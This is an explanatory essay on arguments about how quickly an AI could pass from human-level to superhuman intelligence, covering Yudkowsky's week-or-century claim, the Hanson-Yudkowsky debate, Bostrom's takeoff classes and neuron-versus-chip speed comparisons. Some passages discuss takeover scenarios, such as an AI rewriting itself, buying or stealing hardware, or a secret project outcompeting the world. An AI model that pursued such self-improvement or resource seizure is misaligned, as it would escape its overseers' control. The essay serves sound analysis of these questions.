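# Timescale arguments for how quickly an AI could pass from human-level to superhuman intelligence

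## The claim that an AI could pass the human level in days, and the terms it uses

Timescale arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) concern how long an AI would take to pass from below human intelligence to above it. The best known comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In a December 2008 blog post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, he wrote that a self-improving AI would probably take less than a week or more than a century, since the speeds in between form only a narrow band on a logarithmic scale. He therefore thought it improbable that the change would take months, years or a few decades, the timescales on which people and governments plan.

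Yudkowsky's claim is conditional on an AI that "FOOMs at all", meaning one that keeps improving itself without stalling after a few rounds. He gave no probability in that sentence that such an AI would exist, and the claim could be correct even if every self-improving AI stalls.

The claim also doesn't include a date for human-level AI. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, separates timelines (how long until advanced AI arrives) from takeoff speed (how quickly things change once it has). A person can expect a fast takeoff without knowing when it will begin, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) did in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge. He thought nobody could say whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. But he expected the step from there to superintelligence to be much quicker, and in one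 scenario he put it at weeks or hours.

### The terms

Infrahuman means below human intelligence, and transhuman means above it. In chess, a program that loses to every club player is infrahuman, and one that beats the world champion is transhuman. The claim concerns general intelligence, which has no rating list like the one for chess. The crossing time is how long the AI takes to get from infrahuman to transhuman. It depends on whether the crossing ends when the AI's first abilities pass the human level or when all of them have.

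In a hard takeoff, or FOOM, an AI goes from human-level to superhuman intelligence in hours, days or weeks, and people have no time to respond. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, which leaves time to prepare. LessWrong's wiki entry *AI takeoff* adds that a hard takeoff is local, meaning that it happens in one place and the rest of the world does not advance with it. CeSIA also distinguishes speed from suddenness. An AI could pass through the human range in a week along a smooth curve that somebody might have extrapolated in advance.

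Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism usually proposed for a hard takeoff. An AI does the research that makes a better AI, which then does that research better. Salamon (2011), writing at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), described an AI that "improves the thing that does the improving". A blacksmith does something similar when he forges a better hammer and uses it to forge an even better one, but his own strength and intelligence don't improve.

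How much such a loop matters depends on how much of the work it affects. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book (also called *Superintelligence*), illustrates this with Google. If Google's engineers make search 10% faster, and the company's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the staff save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last, a speedup too small for anyone to notice.

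Yudkowsky's argument uses a prior spread over a logarithmic scale of durations, and much of the later disagreement is about whether a prior should be spread this way. A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before taking some piece of evidence into account. For example, someone who has lost an umbrella thinks, before looking, that it is more likely to be in the hall than in the bath. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so one day and ten days are as far apart as one year and ten years. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude.

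### Good's intelligence explosion and the debate of 2008

The idea of a machine that designs its own successor is older than the argument about speed. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He gave the idea its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

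Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He did not give a duration for the explosion in either his definition or his conclusions. His one relevant remark was that a machine with only ordinary intellectual attainments would be uneconomical, but that if people could build one, they could probably get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". This claim is about money, and inferring a length of time from it requires a further assumption about how quickly a project can double its spending. But later arguments that a machine would cross the human range quickly share its underlying idea, that this range is narrow compared with the distance a machine has to travel to reach it.

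The argument about duration came out of a debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, over whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. They debated in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on a burst of mutual improvement. It will keep the main results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

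The next day Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart's work as the nearest real case he knew. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers would let people build tools for building better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea. Engelbart's team did not come close to displacing anybody despite its large head start, and Hanson wanted to know why a small team of AI minds should be expected to do so.

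Yudkowsky defended the possibility that a single AI could do what UberTool planned. In his comments on Hanson's posts, he focused mainly on three factors: how differently the competitors are designed, how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input, and how much earlier wins help a competitor win again. He thought these explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software, and could buy or steal far more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

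Hanson expected very fast growth, but he disputed the idea that one project could leave everyone else behind. In Yudkowsky's rough description of his view, which Yudkowsky warned that Hanson had not confirmed, AI progress comes mostly from the world economy as a whole, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of it. Growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the thinking, until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double.

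Yudkowsky treats an economic speed-up and an intelligence explosion as different theses, because Hanson's model of an economy run on emulated human brains contains no agent smarter than the smartest human. The difference affects what a crossing time measures. Yudkowsky's picture has a single AI that one could in principle time, while in Hanson's one would have to time the best machines of a whole economy as people and other machines improved them.

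The week-or-century claim arrived about a month into the exchange, and it arrived as an illustration. Yudkowsky was explaining how a forecast can sound startling while assuming very little, and he called his own example "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". He had other grounds for expecting a hard takeoff:

- the feedback from computers doing research on computers
- the closeness of human and chimpanzee brains in design, beside the large difference in what they can do
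- the ease of giving an AI a thousand times more hardware, when humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees

Yudkowsky considered these partly independent, so a hard takeoff could happen even if only one of them were true. Refuting the timescale argument therefore does not refute hard takeoff, and it probably does not address what he cared about most.

### Bostrom's three speeds

It helps to have fixed names for the lengths of time involved, and Bostrom's 2014 book has a convenient set. He asks how long it will take to get from a human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. By the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. (Weeks have no class of their own. A crossing of three weeks falls into the gap between fast and moderate.)

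Yudkowsky's "less than a week" falls in Bostrom's fast class, and his "more than a century" falls at the far end of the slow class. The range Yudkowsky thought improbable covers the whole moderate class and the decades in the slow class. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. He reasoned from the effort going into making a system smarter, divided by how hard the system is to improve, and he expected that effort to climb steeply once the AI supplied much of it. Both writers took a very quick passage seriously, but they disagreed about one lasting months or years, which Bostrom considered a real possibility and Yudkowsky considered unlikely.

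The guide *Superintelligence 6* does not accept Bostrom's argument as it stands. One comment below it objects that the effort going into various projects increases all the time, yet those projects do not grow to rival the rest of the world.

Other writers use the same adjectives for different durations. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord count a takeoff over months, weeks or days as fast and one over years or decades as slow. CeSIA counts a takeoff over days or even hours as fast and one over months as slow. A crossing of six months is therefore fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, moderate for Bostrom and slow for CeSIA, so a survey that asked people only whether they expected a "fast takeoff" would reveal little about the durations they expected.

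### Where the passage starts and ends

People who agreed on the adjectives would still need to agree on when the period being measured starts and ends. If it starts when an AI matches one competent researcher, it could end when the AI exceeds the best researcher alive, or when it exceeds all of humanity working together.

The time an AI takes to pass the human level depends heavily on the end point chosen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best researcher achieves ten times as much as a competent one, that all of humanity achieves as much as 100,000 competent ones, and that the AI's output doubles every two days. Starting from the level of a competent researcher, the AI would match the best researcher after 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days, and all of humanity after 16.6 doublings, or about 33 days. If its output doubled every six months instead, these times would be about twenty months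 and a little over eight years.

This gap nearly closes if each doubling is faster than the one before, as in the scenario from Bostrom's 2009 essay. If the first doubling takes two days and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor, the AI passes the best researcher after about 3.6 days and all of humanity before the fourth day ends. The choice of end point therefore hardly matters to anyone who expects a runaway, though it matters a great deal to anyone who expects steady growth. This may be part of why Yudkowsky did not define "transhuman".

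His readers did run into the problem. In the comments under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, someone signing as Unknown predicted that people would build a superintelligent AI without any attention to its safety and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky took $10 from him and agreed to pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Another reader then asked what would count as the AI and how long the world would have to last. Unknown thought a week was enough, since Yudkowsky seemed to think so. Because nobody had a measure of superhuman intelligence, he proposed that the AI need only be clearly more intelligent than any human being.

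That is a much lower bar than some others in use. Bostrom's chapter, as *Superintelligence 6* describes it, has several levels above the human one. At "crossover", most of the system's further improvement comes from its own actions. At a higher level, a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and "strong superintelligence" is higher still. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer two possible end points: an AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The second could come well after the first. CeSIA mentions rules that let only humans provide certain medical or legal services, and greater AI intelligence would not by itself repeal them.

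The starting point is just as uncertain. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader argued that a machine whose quality of thought reached the human level would immediately be superintelligent, because it would already have other resources that no human has. Another reader doubted that many of these resources would still be unused, since cheap hardware and the text of the internet are useful long before the human level and developers would presumably have used them to get there.

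A reader's complaint in the comments on Yudkowsky's post involves the same ambiguity. The reader had been saying that the climb to the first genius-level AI might run at a human pace, and Yudkowsky kept answering that the climb must eventually become much faster than that. Both can be right, because an AI might take fifteen years to get from the level of a weak student to that of a genius, and one more week to surpass everyone. Its crossing time is a week if measured from genius level, and fifteen years and a week if measured from the weak student's level.

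## The argument from the width of the range, step by step

Yudkowsky made the timescale argument in two short paragraphs of *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, which he posted on 9 December 2008, and he left some of the steps for the reader to fill in. Written out, they are roughly these:

1. The time a self-improving AI could take to pass from infrahuman to transhuman spans many orders of magnitude.
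2. Nothing marks out the part of that span in which people happen to live and plan.
3. The band between 10^15 and 10^19 sequential operations is a small part of the span.
4. So an AI that FOOMs at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century.
5. If an AI is on course to take more than a century, a faster AI will overtake it.
6. So one should expect a crossing in less than a week.

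Yudkowsky says that the slow AI "will be trumped by one of a shorter timescale" but leaves the last line unstated. He probably meant to imply it, since he began the example by asking whether an AI might make the passage in less than a week.

In the fourth step, "FOOM" has to mean any self-improvement that continues past the human level, however long it takes. If it meant only a hard takeoff, no AI could take more than a century to FOOM.

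### From operations to days and years

A sequential operation is one step of a computation that must finish before the next can start. Yudkowsky assumes processor cores running at 2 GHz, which means two billion clock cycles a second, and he counts one operation per cycle. So 10^15 operations take 10^15 divided by 2 × 10^9, or 500,000 seconds. The whole band looks like this:

| Sequential operations | Time at 2 GHz |
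|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.8 days |
| 10^16 | 58 days |
| 10^17 | 1.6 years |
| 10^18 | 16 years |
| 10^19 | 158 years |

The conversion is correct apart from some rounding, which matters little to the argument. An exact week is 1.2 × 10^15 operations and an exact century is 6.3 × 10^18, so a crossing of 120 years would still fall inside the band.

Yudkowsky evidently started with a week and a century and converted them into 10^15 and 10^19 operations, since neither number is special in computer science. That is legitimate, because his claim is about the timescales on which people plan, and the conversion is meant to make those timescales look less natural. A processor's clock ticks about ten million times as fast as a neuron can fire, so a week seems short mainly by the standard of human thought.

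### Antipredictions and the lottery

Yudkowsky called his claim an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold but rules out only a small part of the possible range. He illustrated the idea with a news story about a new national lottery in Australia. A man on the street told a reporter that he would play and that his odds were fifty-fifty, since he would either win or not.

The man was using the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. He mistakenly applied it to "win" and "not win" instead of to the millions of possible combinations of balls, only one of which wins. "You won't win the lottery" is therefore an antiprediction. The forecaster can make it without proving that the man will lose, which nobody can do.

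Yudkowsky thinks people who find "less than a week or more than a century" startling are making a similar mistake. A week and a century are less than four factors of ten apart, while a range that goes down to the shortest times in physics covers dozens. People have many words for the lengths between a week and a century because human life takes place on those timescales. Weeks, months, years, decades and centuries therefore sound like five options of about equal size, and he seems to be ruling out most of them without evidence.

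The lottery is a very favourable example, though. A lottery company builds its equipment to make every combination equally likely, so players know what to treat as equal. Crossing times don't come from a process designed that way, so we can't know what to treat as equal on the same basis.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to the AI case in this respect. Aliens on television tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. He thought "they won't look like humans" was a safe antiprediction, because human bodies are a tiny part of the space of possible bodies, and he said the same about a sense of humour. In the comments, a reader called CarlShuman objected that it is not so unreasonable to expect humour in alien minds, because traits that are useful to many kinds of minds will be common and humans probably have a good share of them. Rhyme, for example, makes a poem easier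 to remember for any creature for whom one word brings similar-sounding words to mind, even though it looks like a human quirk. Another reader replied that humour would be no use to a mind with no social life, and that there are almost certainly other ways to solve whatever problems humour solves.

By this point both readers had gone beyond measuring the space of possible minds and were arguing about what humour does, because knowledge of how a trait arises can outweigh the fact that it occupies a small region of that space. Similarly, knowing what takes the time in AI research could justify thinking a crossing of several years quite likely, however narrow the band looks on a logarithmic scale.

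Yudkowsky called his own version of the argument naive but did not say what a less naive one would contain. In the post, he checks arguments of this sort by asking whether they still fit on a T-shirt after he has worked out the details, because an argument that does probably doesn't need every detail to be true at once. He also prefers conclusions that several separate arguments support. He quotes a passage about lawyers, who avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money or out of jealousy or for revenge, even though "one of these three" is more probable than any single motive. Having several separate arguments for an antiprediction made him "slightly less nervous" about going beyond well-tested generalisations.

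### Hanson's reply: a week as a rate of growth

Hanson answered the same week and was not impressed by the appeal to very short times. A day before his post on antipredictions, Yudkowsky had pointed out that a week is 10^49 Planck intervals (the Planck time is a tiny unit from fundamental physics). In *What Core Argument?* (2008), Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

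Hanson's more serious answer was to convert the week into a growth rate. He assumed that the AI would go from being unimportant to being strong enough to take over the world, a wider range than from just below human intelligence to just above it. He guessed that its capability would have to grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude, or about 60 doublings, which in a week means one doubling every 2.8 hours. He said this was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would estimate. He argued that dozens of factors usually grow together and speed one another up, yet the total still grows at a steady exponential rate, with only rare jumps to a faster one.

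So the same week looks like an ordinary length of time but implies an extraordinary growth rate. Yudkowsky's post also mentions computing power per dollar doubling every eighteen months. At that pace, Hanson's 60 doublings would take 90 years, which is inside the band Yudkowsky thought an AI would probably miss. A forecaster can therefore arrive at an estimate inside the band by treating ordinary past rates of technical progress as some guide to future ones, without giving human timescales any special status.

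Yudkowsky would not have accepted that. He wrote in the post that he did not trust generalisations drawn only from human experience, and every growth rate economists have measured comes from a world in which people did the research. This may be where he and Hanson really disagreed. Hanson treated growth rates under human researchers as evidence about AI, while Yudkowsky thought they would be of little use once AIs were doing the research. Anyone who rejects that evidence has much less reason to prefer one timescale to another.

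### DanielLC's objection

Four years later, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* reposted the post for discussion in a LessWrong series that went through Yudkowsky's old posts in order. It drew one comment, in which DanielLC said that Yudkowsky's question about an AI crossing in less than a week wasn't quite an antiprediction. DanielLC said the antiprediction would be "less than a week or more than a century", and that predicting less than a week would require further evidence.

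DanielLC is right about the logic. The first four steps of the argument give no reason to prefer one side of the band to the other unless one also says how far the range extends on each side. Narrowness also counts against quick crossings as much as slow ones. The band from 10^11 to 10^15 operations, which at 2 GHz runs from 50 seconds to 5.8 days, is exactly as wide as Yudkowsky's. If a width of four orders of magnitude is a reason to expect a miss, an AI will probably miss this band too, which makes "a day or two" as unlikely as "a few years".

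Yudkowsky did use the word "might" in his question. Earlier in the post, he recommends that people thinking about the future ask "Is this possibility allowed to happen, or is it prohibited?" rather than "What will happen?" A crossing in under a week is certainly allowed if one knows nothing about timescales. But at least one reader in 2008, who had been saying that outcomes other than FOOM were possible, complained that Yudkowsky kept replying with arguments that FOOM was possible, as though they proved it inevitable.

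DanielLC did not discuss the claim that a faster AI will overtake a slow one. Only that step could take the argument from "one or the other" to "less than a week", so it deserves closer examination than Yudkowsky gave it.

### Whether a faster AI overtakes a slow one

A fast crossing can be unlikely for each project and still be likely to happen in at least one of them. Suppose n projects are each building a self-improving AI, each has a chance p of a fast crossing, and their outcomes are independent. The chance that none crosses fast is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10% and there are 20 projects, this comes to 88%.

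A crossing that takes more than a century also leaves plenty of time for somebody else to try. The 20 projects could start one at a time, five years apart, and the last could still finish first, even though the slow AI would already have been improving for 95 years. Yudkowsky applies the step only to crossings of more than a century, where it is strongest.

This partly answers DanielLC. The further evidence he asked for only has to show that crossings in less than a week aren't too rare, not that a given AI will probably make one. How common they need to be depends on the number of projects. If p is 1%, 20 projects give only an 18% chance of a fast crossing, and it takes about 210 projects to get back to 88%.

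But the AI that overtakes the slow one only has to be faster than it, and could still take five years. Suppose 20 independent projects start together, and each has a 1% chance of crossing in less than a week, a 10% chance of taking between a week and a century, and an 89% chance of taking longer. The first AI to finish then has an 18% chance of taking less than a week, a 10% chance of taking more than a century, and a 72% chance of taking some time in between. Each project is unlikely to fall within the middle range, as Yudkowsky says, but the first one to finish probably will.

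These numbers are invented, and others give the opposite result. If each project has a 45% chance of crossing in less than a week and a 10% chance of landing in the band, a crossing in less than a week is practically certain. The result depends on how likely a fast crossing is compared with one in the band. Overtaking can eliminate the very slow cases, but it can't establish that the winner takes less than a week. That would require evidence about how probability is spread below a week, the kind of evidence DanielLC said was missing.

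### When twenty projects count as one

The formula also assumes that the projects are independent, but research projects often aren't. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) begins with a finding from the sociology of science that separate teams often make similar advances. This is partly because much of the knowledge they build on is public. Teams that read the same papers tend to succeed at around the same time, and presumably also tend to get stuck on the same problems.

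Engineers who design backup systems face a version of this problem. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes events in which several failures share one cause, which can cancel the benefit of having spares. Three backup pumps are not much help if they all run off the same cable. For self-improving AI, the shared cause might be the speed at which anyone can manufacture chips, or some obstacle that every known design runs into. If 20 projects share one such bottleneck and it alone decides whether a fast crossing can happen, they count as one project, and the chance of at least one fast crossing falls from 88% back to 10%.

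The truth could easily be somewhere in between. Say there is a 50% chance that a shared bottleneck rules out a fast crossing for everybody, and that if it doesn't, each project has an independent 20% chance. A single project then has a 10% chance overall, and the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 49%. Adding more projects can't raise that above 50%, because extra attempts only help with factors that differ between projects, and the bottleneck would stop them all.

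For example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took over Hanson's side of the debate, expects AI to advance gradually but still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Putting one-third into the formula with 20 projects would give 99.97%, which is not what he believes. His one-third is a probability for the world as a whole, and much of his doubt is presumably about how AI progress works in general, so adding projects would not remove it.

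Research managers sometimes hedge against uncertainty by supporting several different experiments or designs at once (Scherer 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*). The designs need to differ, since 20 copies of one design are a poor hedge. Scherer also found that when the value of the outcome is uncertain and has a skewed distribution, the best number of attempts falls as the cost of each one rises. If a self-improving AI needs very expensive hardware, there might be five serious attempts rather than 20. If five fully independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%.

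### What the slow AI does in the meantime

Yudkowsky's picture of one AI trumping another also leaves out how the slow AI would change the world before the fast one starts. An AI that is 80 years into a 158-year crossing might well have been close to human level for decades, and people would have put it to work. It could make a fast crossing more likely by helping with the research, but it could also make one less likely by giving large powers decades of warning that an intelligence explosion was coming. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that large powers with such warning may want to monitor the projects involved or take control of them. Bostrom added that a small project designed from the outset to be secret could be hard to trace.

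If the fast AI gets started, it has to outdo a world that already has the slow one. Christiano argued in a guest contribution to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead normally still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and he considered this conceivable but unlikely. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* sets out a similar position in order to dispute it. The position is that sudden jumps are rare, that no single project could plausibly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that many groups will share the growth by trading and stealing technology.

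Christiano's figure, a 10,000-fold increase, is small next to Hanson's. It is a little over 13 doublings, so an AI that fitted 60 doublings into a week would reach it in about a day and a half, if its productivity rose in step with its capability. If a slow AI had meanwhile made the rest of the world a hundred times as productive, the fast one would need a million-fold increase, or 20 doublings, which would take 2.3 days. A richer world could therefore hardly stay ahead of an AI that crossed in a week, and would have to prevent anyone from starting one. If a slow AI were already decades into its crossing, governments and its owners would have had a long time to decide who may buy the chips.

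## Counting time in a processor's sequential operations

Yudkowsky counted in sequential operations because he saw no reason for a machine to think at a human pace. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* he contrasts "200Hz humans" with 2 GHz processor cores. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a core takes ten million steps for each firing. At that rate, a neuron would take a year to fire 6.3 billion times, while the core completes as many steps in about three seconds.

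By that measure, a week is a very long time. The lower edge of the band, 10^15 operations, takes the core 5.8 days and would take a brain at 200 steps a second about 158,000 years. If those operations amounted to that much thinking, passing from human-level to superhuman intelligence in a week would seem slow.

The figure of 200 Hz is a maximum. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Cached Thoughts* puts most neurons at 10 to 20 firings a second, and AI Impacts estimates that the average human neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second. Using that average would raise the ratio to a billion or more. But the average mostly reflects how often a neuron has a signal to send. The speed of a chain of steps depends on how quickly one neuron can trigger the next, which takes milliseconds, so the maximum rate is the fairer comparison.

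### The hundred-step rule

Slow neurons limit what a brain can do in a moment. Under the hundred-step rule, a rule of thumb in computational neuroscience, any operation proposed for the brain must finish within about 100 sequential firings, however many neurons work in parallel. A person who recognises a friend's face in half a second has had time for 100 steps at 200 Hz. An image-recognition method that needed 1,000 sequential steps would take five seconds, too slow for an animal watching for predators, even if it involved much less total work.

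Yudkowsky thought the brain makes up for its slow serial speed by caching, which means storing old results and looking them up instead of working them out again. Similarly, a program with only a couple of clock cycles to find the sine of an angle has to look it up in an enormous table, while a program with 200 cycles can calculate it. During the 2008 debate Yudkowsky wrote that he suspected the brain's "massive parallelism" was mostly cache lookups. He inferred that a well-designed midsize computer cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain.

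One of his commenters called this patently false, comparing the brain to a graphics processor, whose many small units all do real calculation. The commenter also thought 200 Hz was plenty for a creature whose senses deliver 30 to 60 images a second.

Later neuroscience supports the commenter about the senses. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses gather at least a billion bits a second, while human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. A single 2 GHz core would have at most two clock cycles for each incoming bit. Serial processing at 2008 speeds could not have replaced the parallel work of reducing that input to something usable.

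Deliberate thought is a harder case. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles many fast signals at once, from the slower kind of thinking that takes one thing at a time, and they don't know why the slow kind should require billions of neurons. Meister suggested to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the neurons may be there to switch between tasks, as when a driver glances from the mirror to the speedometer and needs a different 10 bits for each glance. He added that few experiments have explored this, because researchers usually have people or animals repeat the same task. So Yudkowsky's suspicion could still be right about deliberate thought. The figure of 10 bits a second doesn't settle the question, because it measures the brain's output, and a chess move that took an hour to find can be written down in a few bits.

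Language models provide some evidence that nobody had in 2008. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a typical model as having about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must happen in order. Each token therefore takes about 200 sequential steps, with an enormous number of multiplications done in parallel within each step. This is surprisingly close to the hundred-step rule, even though the hardware doesn't have the biological limits behind that rule. A model can chain thousands of tokens together, and somebody may yet find a good design that is more serial. But the systems that have come closest to general thinking do many operations in parallel and relatively few in sequence, as the brain does, and they used far more computing power than a midsize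 cluster had in 2008.

### What one neural step is worth

The ratio of ten million to one assumes that a clock cycle accomplishes as much as a neuron's firing. In discussing the hundred-step argument, a page from the University of Hong Kong's philosophy department makes the general objection that the number of steps in a process depends on how much counts as one step. Pressing "print" is one step for the user but many for the computer, which has to print every letter.

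Let c be the number of sequential processor operations that do the work of one neural step. The machine then runs 10^7/c times as fast as the brain, and the 5.8 days at the lower edge of the band contain the following amounts of brain time:

| Operations per neural step (c) | Speed relative to the brain | Brain time in 10^15 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 158,000 years |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 158 years |
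| 50,000 | 200 | 3.2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 58 days |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 5.8 days |

Yudkowsky's post doesn't give a value for c, and people have since proposed very different ones. A neuron adds up roughly 1,000 inputs before it fires or stays silent. A core that takes the inputs one at a time needs at least 1,000 operations to do the same. Defenders of the comparison often accept that number, which still makes the machine 10,000 times as fast. An engineer who commented on the LessWrong essay thought purpose-built circuits could process all the inputs at once in about ten cycles.

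A reader in a later discussion estimated more than a million clock cycles for one round of firing. The reader modeled 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, as a multiplication of two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices, which takes an H100 (an Nvidia chip for AI work) about a millisecond. This estimate seems too high, because one round of firing requires multiplying the matrix by only a single column of 7,000 numbers, a seven-thousandth of the arithmetic. The chip must still read 49 million connection strengths, or 98 megabytes at two bytes each. According to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), a set of speed measurements on Nvidia chips, an H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second. At that rate, reading the connection strengths takes 29 microseconds, or about 51,000 clock cycles. On this estimate, the chip runs this network, which is far smaller than a brain, about 170 times as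 fast as neurons firing at 200 Hz.

One core working alone does much worse. The LessWrong essay repeats an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. A single core doing one operation per cycle would take 5.8 days to reproduce one second of brain activity. Those 10^15 cycles represent 158,000 years of thought if each replaces a whole round of neural firing, but only one second if each replaces one arithmetic operation. Yudkowsky did write of a population of cores, but his unit doesn't include the number of cores and means very little without it.

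### What the clock leaves out

Clock speeds have hardly changed since 2008, so a count of sequential operations would show almost none of the progress in AI hardware since then. Nvidia's A100 runs at up to 1.41 GHz and the H100 at 1.755 GHz, both slower than the cores in Yudkowsky's example. The improvement came from doing more in each cycle. By the engineer's estimate, an H100 has about 560,000 units that each multiply and add once per cycle, and at its peak the chip performs 10^15 arithmetic operations in about half a second.

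The LessWrong essay takes this as a reason to compare total arithmetic instead. An H100 and a brain are about equal by that measure, though the chip draws 700 watts and the brain 20, and the essay concludes that current models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This overcorrects, because a brain can't use its spare capacity to finish one chain of thought sooner, just as a thousand clerks can't share out one long division to finish it faster. Delay has to be measured separately, and most of the delay in a modern system comes from moving data.

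In the essay's example, an A100 chip takes about 30 clock cycles to read from its nearest cache and 200 to 350 to read from the next. With other overheads, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. At 200 of these larger multiplications per token, each token takes 20 milliseconds, which gives 50 tokens a second. The essay offers this as the reason nobody was serving models much faster. But this limit applies only if the chip is kept busy. If each multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the chip could produce about 1,100 tokens a second, though most of its expensive hardware would be idle.

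Memory also limits speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that a model reads a whole prompt in parallel but must write its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each new token, the chip fetches the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and uses them only once. One read from off-chip memory also takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, compared with a few for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

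*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a small model of seven billion weights, which occupies 14 gigabytes. An A100 reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights for each token takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to about 145 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000. Faster memory doesn't always lower the cost per token. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* compares four Nvidia chips, the fastest with over ten times the memory bandwidth of the slowest, and finds that their ranking by cost per token is the reverse of what was expected.

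Large models also have to be spread over many chips, which then wait for one another. Light travels 15 centimetres in one cycle of a 2 GHz clock, so chips a metre apart can't exchange a signal within a cycle. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of hardware limits from Nvidia's research arm, assume that a system with more than 16 chips needs three rounds of synchronisation per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each. In a model of 100 layers this adds up to 450 microseconds per token, or 900,000 cycles at 2 GHz. Even if arithmetic and memory access were instant, such a system couldn't exceed about 2,200 tokens a second. They calculate that going from 8 chips to 128, a 16-fold increase in hardware, makes Llama-405B about nine times as fast for a single user (from 86 tokens a second to 776).

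### How fast models write in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists measured speeds for the most capable models of autumn 2026: 83 tokens a second for Gemini 4 Carbon and, at their highest effort settings, 97 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 79 for GPT-6 Astra. By the LessWrong essay's estimate that 50 tokens make about 20 words, Claude Opus 5.5 writes about 39 words a second. A fast typist writes about one word a second, and an ordinary reader takes in about four. The comparison with thinking is rougher. English carries about one bit per letter, so 39 words a second is around 200 bits a second, about twenty times the rate that Zheng and Meister give for people.

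Some systems are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. The fastest model on the leaderboard, Celeris-1, reaches 1,663 tokens a second but has no intelligence score listed. The second fastest, K2 Horizon, reaches 681 tokens a second and has an intelligence score of 18, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

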